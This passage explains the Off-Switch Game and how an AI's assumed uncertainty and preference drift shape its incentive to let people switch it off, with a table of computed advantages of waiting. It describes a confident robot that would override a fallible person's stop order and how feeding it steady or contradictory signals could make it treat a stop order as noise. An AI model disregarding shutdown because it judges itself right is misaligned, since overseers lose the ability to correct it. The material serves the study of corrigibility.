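Assuming too little drift may also make an AI system less willing to let people correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a simple model. A robot can take an action worth U to a person, but it doesn't know U exactly. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

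A perfectly rational person allows the action only if U is positive. Waiting therefore gives the robot the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones, and its advantage over the best alternative is

advantage of waiting = average of max(U, 0) − max(average of U, 0)

This advantage is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. If the robot is certain of U, the advantage is zero, and it becomes negative if the person might make a mistake, because the robot believes it already knows the right answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of U has reason to wait only for a perfectly rational person. They also point out that deference isn't always desirable, since a self-driving car shouldn't let a toddler switch it off.

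A robot that assumes our preferences drift keeps some reason to defer to us, because its uncertainty about them can't fall below a floor. This answers the objection that a robot will become more certain of our preferences as it learns, and so lose its reason to defer just as it becomes most experienced.

How much remains depends on how much drift the robot assumes. In the table, the robot's best estimate of U is 0.5, stochasticity is 1, and the robot is as uncertain as a learner would be just after an observation. The fallible person wrongly stops an action worth 0.5 about 8% of the time and makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. These figures are again calculations.

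| What the robot assumes | Uncertainty (variance) | Advantage of waiting, perfect person | Advantage of waiting, fallible person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drift, after 1,000 observations | 0.001 | 0.000 | −0.038 |
| Volatility of 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.007 | −0.026 |
| Volatility of 1 | 0.62 | 0.125 | 0.10 |

With slow drift, the advantage remains only if the person is close to perfect and asking carries almost no penalty. With fast drift, the robot defers to the fallible person too. The figures assume bell-shaped uncertainty and a particular pattern of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of error. The robot's choice still depends on the balance between its own uncertainty and the person's mistakes.

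Assuming drift therefore only partly answers the objection. It keeps the robot from becoming completely certain, but a developer who raised the assumed volatility just to make the robot defer would also make it follow noise and become easier to manipulate. Drift also keeps the robot uncertain only about things it already represents. A robot that tracks how long an answer should be but cannot represent whether the answer is honest will never become uncertain about honesty, however much drift it assumes.

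Attacks on the robot's learning rate also affect its reason to defer. Someone who feeds it steady signals can lower its volatility estimate until it sees almost no value in waiting. In the worked example, contradictory signals raise the learner's uncertainty from 0.095 to 0.50, which should make it more willing to ask. But they also teach it that what people tell it is mostly noise, so it may treat an order to stop as noise too. Developers who want a system to obey that order shouldn't let its obedience depend on an estimate that its users, or the system itself, can change.
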